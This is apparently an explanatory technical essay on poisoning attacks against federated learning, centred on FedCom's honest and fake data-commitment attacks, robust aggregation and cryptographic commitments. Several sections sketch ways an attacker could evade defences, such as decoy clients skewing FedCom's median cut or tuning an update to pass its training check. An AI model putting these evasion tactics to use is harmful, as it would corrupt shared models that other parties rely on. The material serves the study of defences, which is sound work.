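# Honest and fake data commitments as poisoning attacks on federated learning

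## Federated learning, poisoning and what a commitment guarantees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold but do not share. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server, called the aggregator, combines these changes into a shared model. The clients may be phones that train a keyboard to predict the next word, or organisations with records they cannot pool. Because the aggregator sees neither the data nor the training, a malicious client can corrupt the shared model, an attack called poisoning.

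Some defences require each client to commit to its data first, so that the aggregator can later check the client's update against the commitment. In *FedCom*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2021) named two ways for an attacker to respond. An honest commitment is built truthfully from poisoned data, while a fake commitment is built from clean data that was not used to produce the update. Whether either can work depends on how a round of training runs and what a commitment guarantees.

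### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, together with its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. At the start of round $t$ the aggregator picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$, the long list of numbers that defines the model. Each chosen client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It takes a small batch of them, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and goes on to the next batch. After a set number of passes over its data it returns its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The aggregator then takes a weighted average:

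$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

Both sums run over the clients that took part in the round. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all clients, which is equivalent only if every client takes part, since otherwise the weights would not add up to one. A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples has 60% of the weight in the new model. The aggregator normally has to trust the $n_k$ that the client reports, because the examples never leave the device.

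If a client takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging the models and averaging the gradients give the same result, so "update" can mean either. FedAvg was designed to let clients do more work between rounds, which cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the 2016 experiments. It remains a common starting point, and the protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) builds on FedAvg as the most efficient base when clients' data differ.

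Clients' data usually differ. A phone, for example, holds what one person typed or photographed. If each client instead received a random share of all the examples, its data would be a fair sample of the whole, and a model's expected error on that data would equal its error on everyone's. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. McMahan and colleagues use "non-IID" for the setting where a client's error function can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall one. Honest clients with non-IID data send updates that point in different directions, which makes a dishonest client harder to recognise.

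### Ways of poisoning the model

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then trains on them as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker writes or alters the update directly. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "model poisoning" for federated learning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They pointed out that an attacker who takes over a client controls its data, training procedure, learning rate and the update it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. A model poisoner can therefore send any vector, while a data poisoner can send only updates that the prescribed training would produce from some dataset.

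Against a plain average, that freedom is decisive. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can steer any fixed weighted sum to any result it likes. Let the aggregator compute $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, with every weight non-zero, and let the attacker, client $n$, want the outcome $U$. It sends

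$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and the honest contributions cancel. Take three clients with equal weights and look at one parameter. The honest clients send 2 and 4, the attacker wants −10 and sends −36, and the average is (2 + 4 − 36)/3 = −10. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates. One that has to estimate them will land near its goal instead of on it.

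Attacks also differ in purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade the model on all inputs, from integrity attacks, which change its behaviour on a few. Availability attacks are called "untargeted" in the federated-learning literature. Among integrity attacks, a targeted attack changes the prediction for a small number of chosen samples, while a backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger. The trigger can be a small patch that the attacker adds to an image or something already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird but handles everything else normally.

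Data poisoning and model poisoning can each be used to cause untargeted damage or to plant a backdoor. Sending random noise as an update is untargeted model poisoning, while adding striped cars labelled "bird" to the training data is a backdoor by data poisoning. The purpose matters to the defender because untargeted damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, and a backdoor is designed not to.

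### Robust aggregation

The oldest defences leave the clients unchanged and replace the server's averaging of their updates with another aggregation rule. In this literature, a client is Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients among $n$.

Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it, and adopts the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses a trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. In the example above, the median of 2, 4 and −36 is 2, so the attacker's huge number has very little effect.

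Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove that it is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure an aggregation rule's robustness by dividing the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates by the variance of the honest updates, and taking the worst case. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, this ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, the bound is 4/12, so even the best possible rule can be off by a squared distance of a third of the honest variance. An attacker can therefore cause a larger error when the honest updates differ more from each other.

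The original guarantees relied on assumptions that excluded this difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest updates were independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and Yin and colleagues assumed that every machine's data came from a single source. Neither assumption holds for non-IID data. In 2021 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Krum lost accuracy on such data even without an attacker, because it adopts one client's model and that model fits one client's data. Multi-Krum, which averages several clients' models, did better. NIST warns more generally that a motivated attacker can write the defence into its own optimisation problem and search for the most harmful update that the defence will accept.

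All of these rules use only the updates. Blanchard and colleagues remarked in 2017 that agreeing on an update does not let machines check whether anyone computed it correctly on real data. Commitments are one attempt to provide such a check.

### Hiding and binding

To make a cryptographic commitment to a message $m$, a sender publishes a short value $C$ computed from $m$ and a random number $r$. The sender can later open the commitment by revealing $m$ and $r$. The commitment is hiding, which means that $C$ does not reveal $m$ before the opening, and binding, which means that the sender cannot open the same $C$ to a different message.

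Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, defines hiding and binding as games. In the hiding game, an adversary chooses two messages, receives a commitment to one of them and guesses which it is. The scheme is hiding if the adversary does at most negligibly better than chance. In the binding game, the adversary tries to produce one commitment with valid openings to two different messages. The scheme is binding if the adversary has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

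The simplest construction uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short digest that is infeasible to reverse:

$$C = \mathrm{Hash}(m, r).$$

Zhao and colleagues explain the idea with a guessing game in which two players each name a number and the larger wins. Whoever speaks second can easily win. If both must first publish a digest of their number, neither can change it after hearing the other's. The digest in this example leaves out $r$, so it would not hide a small number. If the number lies between 1 and 100, the opponent can hash all hundred candidates and see which digest matches. Guo had to repair a similar leak in VeriFL, an earlier protocol that Guo had co-written. VeriFL clients revealed deterministic hashes of their inputs, so an adversary could identify any input that had only a few possible values.

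The other common form is the Pedersen commitment,

$$C = mG + rH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a finite group of prime order $q$, $m$ and $r$ are whole numbers below $q$, and $mG$ means $G$ added to itself $m$ times. Hiding is perfect here. For any other message $m'$ there is exactly one $r'$ that yields the same $C$, so $C$ on its own carries no information about $m$. Binding is weaker and rests on an assumption. Suppose a sender did find two openings, so that $mG + rH = m'G + r'H$. Then $H = hG$ with $h = (m-m')/(r'-r)$, computed modulo $q$, and the sender has found the discrete logarithm of $H$, which the scheme assumes to be infeasible.

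Pedersen commitments are also additive, so the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two messages. This suits protocols that sum updates. A client can commit to a whole model by rounding its parameters to integers and committing to each one.

Suppose a clinic holds 40 scans but wants more influence over the shared model than that would give it. The protocol requires the clinic to commit to the size of its dataset. The clinic chooses $m = 400$ and, to keep the numbers small, $r = 7$, and publishes $C = 400G + 7H$. When the aggregator asks for the opening, the clinic reveals 400 and 7, and the equation holds, so FedAvg will weight the clinic as if it had 400 scans. Binding guarantees only that the clinic can't later open $C$ as a different number, such as the true count of 40.

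The same is true when the message is a model instead of a count. In *Brave* (2024), a protocol for federated learning without a central server, every participant broadcasts a Pedersen commitment to its local model. The commitment prevents the participant from altering the model later, but a malicious participant can still commit to a model it made up.

### Proofs, masks and two senses of "verifiable"

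A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a hidden value satisfies a stated relation without disclosing anything else about the value. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier. Soundness means that a prover who does not know a suitable secret cannot convince the verifier. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

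The clinic could, for example, prove that the number inside $C$ lies between 1 and 500. The proof would be valid, because 400 is in that range. Zero-knowledge proofs can show how committed values relate to one another, including that one was computed from another in a prescribed way, but they cannot show that the committed values match the actual scans.

Secure aggregation is meant to hide each client's update from the aggregator while still letting it compute the total. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one of them adds and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates 3 and 5 and share the mask 40, the aggregator receives 43 and −35, learns little from either, and adds them to get 8. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that this also stops the server from spotting an anomalous update or tracing it to its sender. Krum and the median require comparing individual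 updates, and although some protocols make these comparisons under encryption, Lesaignoux and colleagues describe the comparisons and distance computations as resource-intensive.

Papers use "verifiable aggregation" for two different guarantees. Often it means that the aggregator proves to the clients that it combined their updates correctly. VeriFL and the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues both have this goal. In the latter, the aggregator drops updates that are too dissimilar from the rest and publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it computed the similarities, applied the threshold and averaged the remaining updates as specified. A poisoned update that clears the threshold goes into the average, and the proof still verifies because the aggregator followed the protocol. Guo states that even a maliciously secure protocol of this type does not prevent poisoning by clients that change their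 inputs.

The phrase can also mean that the aggregator checks what the clients submit, for instance by requiring a proof that each update stays within a set bound. In this case, the client is the party suspected of cheating and must supply the proof. Only this kind of verification is relevant to poisoning, and a scheme may well provide just the other kind.

### What a client commits to

The guarantee also depends on what clients commit to. In Brave and in the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, they commit to their updates. This ensures that the update included in the average is the one the client fixed beforehand, but it gives the aggregator nothing to compare that update with.

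A client can instead commit cryptographically to its training data, which stay hidden, and the aggregator can then ask for evidence that the update came from those data. In FedCom, each client hands over a summary of its data, an artificial dataset of averaged samples. Zhao and colleagues call this summary a "data commitment", but it is not a cryptographic commitment because the aggregator can read it. The aggregator runs the client's model on the summary and compares the summary with those of other clients. Honest and fake commitment attacks arise only where clients commit to data or to a summary of data, because a client that commits only to its update makes no claim about where the update came from.

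## Honest and fake commitments, and why an aggregator cannot fully check them

In FedCom, each client builds its own data summary. For every training example, the client finds the $m$ most similar examples, averages them and adds the average to the summary. A malicious client can run this procedure on data it does not train on, or on data it has made up. Zhao and colleagues considered this problem only when they tested the scheme.

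### Where the two attacks come from

Zhao and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning in their description of the attacker. They assume that attackers can collude, know the aggregation rule and see the honest clients' models, but they leave the data summary out of this description. They add the honest and fake commitment attacks later, in the experimental settings, and only for FedCom. They describe the attacker's choice of whether to summarise poisoned or clean data as "beyond control of FedCom" and therefore test the two attacks separately.

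In one experiment with handwritten digits, the attacker relabels every 1 as a 2, every 2 as a 3, and so on, and trains on the result. With an honest commitment, the attacker's summary contains averaged images of 1s labelled 2. With a fake commitment, the attacker summarises an untouched copy of the data instead, so the averaged 1s are labelled 1.

"Honest" therefore describes how the client built the commitment and doesn't imply that the data is clean. In fact, the honest commitment is the one that contains the poison. A fake commitment contains clean data and can accurately summarize real images, but the client falsely implies that its update came from them.

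Zhao and colleagues ran both versions of the label-flipping attack and of a subtler attack that keeps the labels but alters the images so that a model trained on them makes more errors. FedCom's accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack in either version, with up to 40% of the 20 clients malicious.

They ran only one version of model poisoning because they count all model poisoning as fake commitment, reasoning that a model poisoner has no dataset that matches its crafted model. For example, a client that submits random noise has no data behind the noise to summarise, so its summary has to come from somewhere else.

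This reasoning does not cover every model poisoner. Zhao and colleagues classify the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues as model poisoning, but the client in that attack trains on a poisoned dataset before scaling up the result so that the backdoor survives averaging. Such a client could summarise its poisoned data truthfully. Its commitment would then be honest in FedCom's sense, even though its update would differ from what the training produced.

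### Three claims behind an accepted update

An aggregator that accepts an update because it fits a commitment is relying on three claims:

1. The committed data is genuine, meaning that the examples are real and the client has given them their labels in good faith.
2. The committed data is the data the client used for training.
3. The client trained on it as prescribed and sent the result unaltered.

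In an honest commitment attack, the client trains on the data it committed to and follows the prescribed procedure, so only the claim that the data is genuine is false. In a fake commitment attack with flipped labels, the client commits to genuine data but runs the prescribed training on a different dataset. If a client instead trains on its clean committed data and then reverses the sign of the gradient, the data is genuine and the client used it, but the update is not the result of the prescribed training. In the scaled backdoor attack with a truthful commitment, the client commits to false data and also alters the result of training.

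A protocol can in principle check whether an update came from training on the committed data, because the client has fixed both the update and the data. This check does not show that the data is genuine, which depends on how the data relates to the world.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two questions. Each client publishes cryptographic commitments to its training batches before training starts, and commits to each gradient before it learns which rounds the verifiers will audit. For an audited round, a committee of verifiers recomputes the gradient from the committed batch without seeing the batch. The committee then compares the result with the client's committed gradient, allowing a small tolerance because its arithmetic differs slightly from that of the client's hardware.

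In one test, Su and colleagues had the attacker submit a gradient computed from replaced labels, while the verifiers recomputed it from the original ones. They tried this on an image classifier and two language models, attacking a fifth of 2,000 training steps on each and auditing every step. No attack succeeded, and the check rejected no honest gradient. If the attacker had swapped the same labels before committing, the verifiers would have recomputed the gradient from the swapped labels and found that it matched. Su and colleagues say that they do not aim to determine whether a client's dataset is benign, and that faithful training on poisoned data is outside the scheme's scope.

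Proofs of training have the same limit. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns a method that builds decision trees, defines a valid proof to mean that the prover knows a dataset from which the training algorithm produces the model. A prover can meet this condition with an invented dataset.

### The case FedCom leaves out

Training data and committed data can each be clean or poisoned, which gives four cases:

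| | Clean committed data | Poisoned committed data |
|---|---|---|
| **Client trains on clean data** | Honest participation | Harmless update, misleading commitment (absent from FedCom) |
| **Client trains on poisoned data** | Fake commitment attack | Honest commitment attack, if both datasets are the same |

The condition in the last cell matters because a client could commit to mildly poisoned data but train on heavily poisoned data, and that commitment would not be honest either. A client that submits noise fits neither row because it does not train.

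Zhao and colleagues do not discuss a client that trains on clean data and commits to poisoned data. Such a client's update does no damage, but in a scheme that compares clients with one another, its commitment affects how the aggregator judges the others. The client can therefore serve as a decoy for an accomplice.

FedCom scores every client and gives zero weight to those below the median score. Suppose there are four honest clients, one poisoner and two decoys. When the decoys commit truthfully, the honest clients score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the decoys 0.85 and 0.75, and the poisoner 0.5. The median is 0.75, so the poisoner gets no weight. If the decoys instead commit to absurd data and their scores fall to 0, with the other scores unchanged, the median drops to 0.5. The poisoner is then no longer below the median, so its update goes into the average.

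In practice the other scores would change too. FedCom measures how far each summary is from the pool of all other summaries, and compares that distance with the mean and spread of the distances across clients. A few extreme summaries raise the mean and widen the spread, which makes a moderately poisoned summary look ordinary. If the decoys' false data resembles the poisoner's, it also pulls the pool towards the poisoner's summary. The decoys lose their own influence on the model, but an attacker that controls several clients may accept that loss. The experiments did not include this trick, so how well it would work against FedCom is unknown. It would not help against a scheme like OPFL, where a decoy would only fail its own audit because each client's gradient is checked only against that client's own committed data.

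### Why identical messages get identical verdicts

Honest commitment attacks raise a difficulty that no improvement in the checking procedure can remove. Suppose a hospital in a mining region contributes chest scans. Many of its patients have silicosis, a lung disease from inhaled mineral dust that can resemble tuberculosis on a scan. The hospital labels as silicosis a pattern that other hospitals label as tuberculosis, and for its patients the label is correct. Suppose also that an attacker holds the same images and has made up the same labels, in order to teach the shared model to miss tuberculosis. Both take part in the protocol:

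1. Both hold the same dataset $D$, bit for bit. A doctor's diagnosis stands behind the hospital's labels and not behind the attacker's, but that difference is not in the files.
2. Both commit by computing $C = \mathrm{Hash}(D, r)$ with a random $r$. The attacker draws $r$ in the same way as the hospital, so each possible commitment is equally likely to come from either. In FedCom, both would compute the same averages and submit the same summary.
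3. Both start from the current model $w_t$ and train on $D$ as prescribed. With the same random choices during training, they arrive at the same update.
4. Both can prove that their update came from the prescribed training on the data inside $C$. The statement is true in both cases, so the verifier accepts both proofs.
5. The aggregator applies its rule to these messages, the other clients' messages and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Since all of these are the same in both cases, the verdict is the same too.

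For a rule that involves chance, the last step becomes a statement about probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{reject} \mid \text{attacker}] = \Pr[\text{reject} \mid \text{hospital}].$$

A rule that rejects this attacker 90% of the time also rejects this hospital 90% of the time. Watching the client over many rounds does not help, because the attacker can follow the protocol in every round. Stronger cryptography does not help either, because the attacker never has to prove anything false.

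The core of this argument predates the schemes it applies to. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) argues, for updates alone, that the server cannot tell whether a "weird" update comes from a malicious worker or from one with highly unrepresentative data. The server should ignore the first kind of update, but the second may be a valuable source of specialised data. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes the same point. Commitments and proofs do not remove the ambiguity, because the hospital and the attacker can produce them equally well.

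A fake commitment attack lacks this protection. Its update is not what the committed data would produce, so an aggregator with a precise enough test can detect the mismatch. FedCom's test is rough because it has only averaged samples to work with, but better tools can improve detection of this kind of attack.

### What the argument assumes and leaves open

The identical-messages argument holds only if the aggregator has no evidence about the data beyond what the protocol delivers. A second doctor's reading of the same scans, for example, could distinguish the hospital from the attacker. The argument also needs an honest client that could plausibly hold the attacker's data. Nobody who knows the digits would honestly label every handwritten 1 as a 2, so an aggregator that saw those labels next to the images could safely refuse them, using its knowledge of what a 1 looks like as outside evidence.

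Signatures alone do not supply such evidence, because they show only who sent a commitment. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest that clients sign their commitments together with the session and round number, which stops anyone from reusing an old submission or submitting as an outsider. The hospital and the attacker would then send different signatures, but this helps the aggregator only if it already knows something about the sender, for instance that the hospital treats miners. The same problem arises with only one client if the hospital's own data manager turns malicious and invents the labels, because the signature is the same as it would have been on genuine labels.

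Even where the argument applies, it rules out less than it may appear to, because it compares one attacker with one honest client who has the same data and does not account for how common each is. Suppose there are 1,000 honest clients and 50 attackers, all the attackers use the silicosis labels, and 1% of the honest clients hold such labels legitimately. A rule that rejects everyone with these labels removes all 50 attackers and 10 honest clients. The rule works well on average, but the honest clients it removes are all hospitals with unusual patients. If 30% of the honest clients held such labels, the same rule would remove 300 of them to stop 50 attackers.

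The aggregator may also be able to limit the damage without identifying the attacker, but only up to a point, as a model with a single parameter shows. Suppose nine hospitals have data that fit the value 0 best, a tenth has data that fit 10, and the aggregator aims for the average over honest clients. The right answer is 1 if the tenth hospital is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The aggregator receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The median gives 0, which is wrong if the tenth hospital is honest, and the plain average gives 1, which is wrong if it is malicious.

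The calculation generalises. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients report the value $a$ and the rest report 0. The two right answers are $\delta a$ and 0, so the worst-case error is at least $\delta a/2$. If all the clients are honest, the variance of their values is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)a^2$. Substituting for $a^2$ gives

$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 a^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta}{4(1-\delta)}\,\zeta^2 .$$

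With $\delta = 0.1$ and $a = 10$, the variance is 9 and the bound is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 above. The 2020 bucketing paper proves a lower bound on the error of any optimisation algorithm in this setting, even when every honest client's error function is smooth and strongly convex, one of the easiest cases in optimisation. It concludes that no algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the true optimum while malicious workers take part.

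In the one-parameter example, if no honest hospital could be further than 1 from the rest, the aggregator could cap every value at 1 and lose little. The aggregator therefore needs to know how far honest clients can differ to put an upper limit on the damage. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states more generally that no meaningful guarantee of robustness is possible without a bound on the differences between honest workers.

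### Free choice of input in secure computation

Cryptographers had accepted a similar limit before federated learning existed. In secure computation, several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. Goldreich's 1998 manuscript *Secure Multi-Party Computation* defines security by comparison with an ideal model, in which each party gives its input to a trusted third party that computes the function and returns the results. A protocol is secure if anything an adversary can achieve in it is also achievable in the ideal model.

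In the ideal model, an honest party with input $z$ hands over $z$, but a malicious party may hand over any other $z'$ of the same length. Goldreich lists this substitution, refusing to take part, and stopping early as three things that no protocol can prevent. He adds that one cannot even speak of the "correct input" to a protocol, because a party can always change its input.

In federated learning, the ideal model prevents fake commitment attacks but not honest commitment attacks. The function to compute is "train on the submitted dataset and return the update". The trusted party does the training itself, so no client can pass off an update that came from somewhere else. An honest commitment attack still works because the attacker submits poisoned data and the trusted party trains on it. A cryptographic protocol that perfectly imitates the ideal model will have the same weakness.

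The function can test its inputs. Goldreich allows functions that are defined only for inputs with some efficiently checkable property and return an error symbol for all other inputs. For instance, the trusted party could refuse a dataset with impossible pixel values or more than 500 scans. But such a test can depend only on the submitted data, so the mining hospital and its imitator will either both pass or both fail.

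For the same reason, Guo warns that the repaired VeriFL does not prevent poisoning through changed inputs. Guo places these attacks, and attempts to infer private information from the published total, outside the scope of secure computation. Guo also mentions a weakness that cryptography can fix. VeriFL adds updates modulo a large prime $q$, so a malicious client can choose an input that makes the total wrap around. With $q = 101$ and honest inputs of 3 and 5, a client that sends 95 turns a total of 103 into 2. Guo suggests preventing this with range proofs, like the clinic's proof that its number lay between 1 and 500, though these are inefficient.

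The repaired protocol does use commitments, for a narrower purpose. Clients commit to the random seeds behind the masks on their inputs, and open these commitments only after the server has published the masked total. Malicious clients can still choose any sum for their inputs, but they have to fix it before they learn the result, and any later change will almost certainly be noticed.

In VeriFL, a client's input is its update, so data poisoning and model poisoning both count as a free choice of input. If a protocol instead treats the training data as the input, model poisoning becomes a departure from the protocol, which a check can detect. The client can still choose its dataset.

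## The case for comparing clients' data with one another

An aggregator that cannot verify a client's dataset can still compare it with other clients' datasets. To change the shared model's behaviour, a poisoner has to send an update that differs from what honest data would produce. If the client declares the data it used for that update, the data should look unusual beside the other clients' data. If it declares clean data instead, the update should perform poorly on that data. The aggregator needs neither its own clean test set nor heavy cryptography to detect either problem.

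Zhao and colleagues also argue that although honest clients' datasets differ when data is non-IID, the task limits how much. Photographs of two people's faces can be very dissimilar, but hardly more so than a face and an aeroplane. Checking an update against the client's own data avoids the problem of differences between honest clients, because it doesn't involve comparing their data. Research on pricing data lends some support to comparing datasets. *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the distance between a client's data and a reference set to estimate how well a model trained on that data would perform.

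### How FedCom scores a client

FedCom turns this case into an algorithm. In the client's summary, the artificial sample for training example $p_k$ is the average of $\Gamma_k$, its $m$ nearest examples:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p \in \Gamma_k} p .$$

The summary therefore holds as many artificial samples as the client has examples. A single average of the whole dataset would reveal less, but it would lose the spread of the data and the shape of its edges, which the aggregator needs.

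The aggregator then gives each client a data credit. It takes one feature at a time, such as the brightness of one pixel, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the client's values and the pooled values of all other clients. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average gap between numbers of the same rank after both lists are sorted. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 7 have gaps of 1, 1 and 4, so their distance is 2. Zhao and colleagues prefer this measure to the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because it still works when two datasets do not overlap.

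Averaging over the features gives the client's total distance $d_i$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of these distances across clients, and $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$DC_i = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.0. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation about 0.40. The first four clients get credits between 0.60 and 0.77, and the last gets 0.02.

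The data credit penalizes a single outlier more than outliers in a group. If one client in 20 differs from 19 identical ones, its credit is almost zero. If eight of the 20 differ from the rest by the same amount, each of the eight gets 0.11 and the honest clients get 0.79. These values stay the same however extreme the eight datasets are, because the outliers themselves widen the spread.

The training credit uses the update. In every round the aggregator computes the loss, a measure of the model's error, on the client's own summary before and after the client's training. Let $l_i$ be the decrease. Then

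$$TC_i = \begin{cases} 0, & l_i \le 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{\sum_{l_j>0}|l_i-l_j|}, & l_i>0. \end{cases}$$

A client scores zero if its model got worse on the data it supposedly learned from. The other clients score higher if their loss fell by about as much as everyone else's. Zhao and colleagues reason that clients with the same task, model and training settings should converge at roughly the same pace.

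The final score is the product $DC_i \cdot TC_i$, so a client needs both credits to be high. The aggregator drops every client below the median score and averages the others' models, weighted by dataset size as in FedAvg. It computes the data credit once, before training starts, and the training credit in every round.

### One round, worked through

Suppose five clients have equal data credits, so only the training credit matters. Four are honest and reduce the loss on their summaries by 0.30, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.31. The attacker has committed to clean data but sent a model trained on flipped labels, which raises the loss on its clean summary by 0.05. The third column below gives the credits for this round, and the fourth gives the credits if the attacker instead reduces the loss by 0.29.

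| Client | Loss decrease | Credit, attacker at −0.05 | Credit, attacker at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.30 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Honest 2 | 0.28 | 11.1 (dropped) | 10.0 (dropped) |
| Honest 3 | 0.32 | 14.3 | 10.0 (dropped) |
| Honest 4 | 0.31 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Attacker | −0.05 or 0.29 | 0 (dropped) | 14.3 |

For the attacker at 0.29, the gaps to the other clients are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. They add up to 0.07, and 1/0.07 is about 14.3. This equals the median, so the attacker stays in, while the honest clients at 0.28 and 0.32 are excluded because their progress was slightly less typical.

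An attacker could plausibly reach 0.29 with a backdoor. If a client trains mostly on clean pictures and adds a few striped cars labelled "bird", its model improves on clean pictures much as an honest model would. A summary of clean data contains no striped cars, so it can't reveal the backdoor.

The example also shows that the cut can remove honest clients even when it works. It removes honest client 2 in the round where the attacker scores zero. With 20 clients and no ties, cutting at the median removes ten clients every round, so at least two of them are honest even if all eight attackers are removed. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that FedCom without an attack was about as accurate as FedAvg. Their clients' data were apparently similar enough for the model to do without half the clients.

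### Which credit catches which attack

Zhao and colleagues designed the data credit to counter data poisoning and the training credit to counter model poisoning. The data credit should therefore catch honest commitments to poisoned data, and the training credit should catch fake commitments. Most of their test cases fit this expectation. A client that sends random noise has a model that does badly on any sensible summary, so its training credit is zero. If a client alters its images and summarises them truthfully, the pixel values in its summary change, which lowers its data credit.

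The case is weaker for label flipping with an honest commitment. Relabelling every 1 as a 2 does not change the images, and the data credit, as Zhao and colleagues define it, compares one feature at a time without sorting the samples by label. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the 784 pixel distances are therefore the same as for clean data. If the label counts as another feature, it adds only one term to those 784, and shifting every label by one does not change that term when all ten digits are equally common.

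The training credit may be what catches this attacker. A shared model that already reads digits well has a high loss on a summary with shifted labels, and one round of training on those labels lowers it sharply. If an attacker joined the four honest clients above and its loss fell by 1.5, its credit would be 0.2 and theirs about 0.8. The effect would be weak in the first rounds, when the shared model can't yet read digits and every client's loss falls from the same level. The published results don't settle this, because they show the final model's accuracy and not the two credits separately.

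### What the experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests with 20 clients on two datasets. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they divided so that each client had all ten digits but in skewed proportions. The other contained movement data from 20 smartphone users doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. This data was naturally but only mildly non-IID, because people move in slightly different ways. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset.

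Two of the four attacks poisoned the model. One used random Gaussian noise, and the other, the "Krum attack", crafted an update that stayed close to the honest ones while pushing the model the wrong way. The remaining two were the data-poisoning attacks already described, label flipping and the image-altering attack, which is called back-gradient. The original back-gradient attack also flips labels, but Zhao and colleagues left them unchanged to make the attack less conspicuous.

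Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of logistic regression under plain FedAvg by 45.12% on the digits and 27.17% on the activity data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the digits being divided less evenly among clients. Honest updates that point in different directions partly cancel, which leaves a smaller combined update to counteract the noise. Krum and Multi-Krum withstood noise and label flipping but failed against the Krum attack and back-gradient. FedCom kept roughly its normal accuracy under all four attacks.

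For label flipping and back-gradient, the plots show separate FedCom curves for honest and fake commitments, on both datasets and with both models. For noise and the Krum attack, they show a single FedCom curve because both attacks count as fake commitment. The evidence on honest commitments therefore comes from two attacks, and it consists of curves and a table of ticks and crosses, without exact accuracies for FedCom.

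A bigger gap is that none of these experiments includes an attack designed against FedCom; the Krum attack exploits Krum's rule. An attacker that knows FedCom's rule, as the paper's threat model assumes, could test its update on its clean summary before sending it and adjust the update until the loss falls by a typical amount. This constrains the update only loosely, because a logistic regression for these digits has 7,850 parameters and the training credit depends on one number. Zhao and colleagues also left backdoors to future work, so the tests omit the attack best suited to passing the training check.

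### A summary that binds little and reveals something

FedCom's summary is not hiding, because the aggregator can read it. It also does not bind the client to a dataset. An aggregator that keeps the first summary can stop the client from replacing it later, but the client never opens anything, and no step links the averages in the summary to the examples used in training.

Zhao and colleagues claim that the summary discloses no original sample, and that reversing the averaging "could be difficult". They offer no proof, and small cases are easy to reverse. If three examples have values 1, 2 and 4, and $m = 2$, each artificial sample is the average of a different pair, so the summary is 3, 2.5 and 1.5. These add up to 7, the sum of the originals, and subtracting twice each average from 7 gives 1, 2 and 4. In general, the summary gives one equation per example for every feature, so an aggregator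 that worked out which examples went into each average could often recover them all. Working that out is hard with thousands of examples, but no algebra is needed if a phone holds ten nearly identical photographs of one face, because their average is a picture of that face.

A larger $m$ protects the client better but leaves the aggregator less to compare. At $m = 1$, each "average" would be a single neighbour, so the summary would consist of real examples. As $m$ grows, the samples move closer to the overall mean.

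### The dataset size that nobody checks

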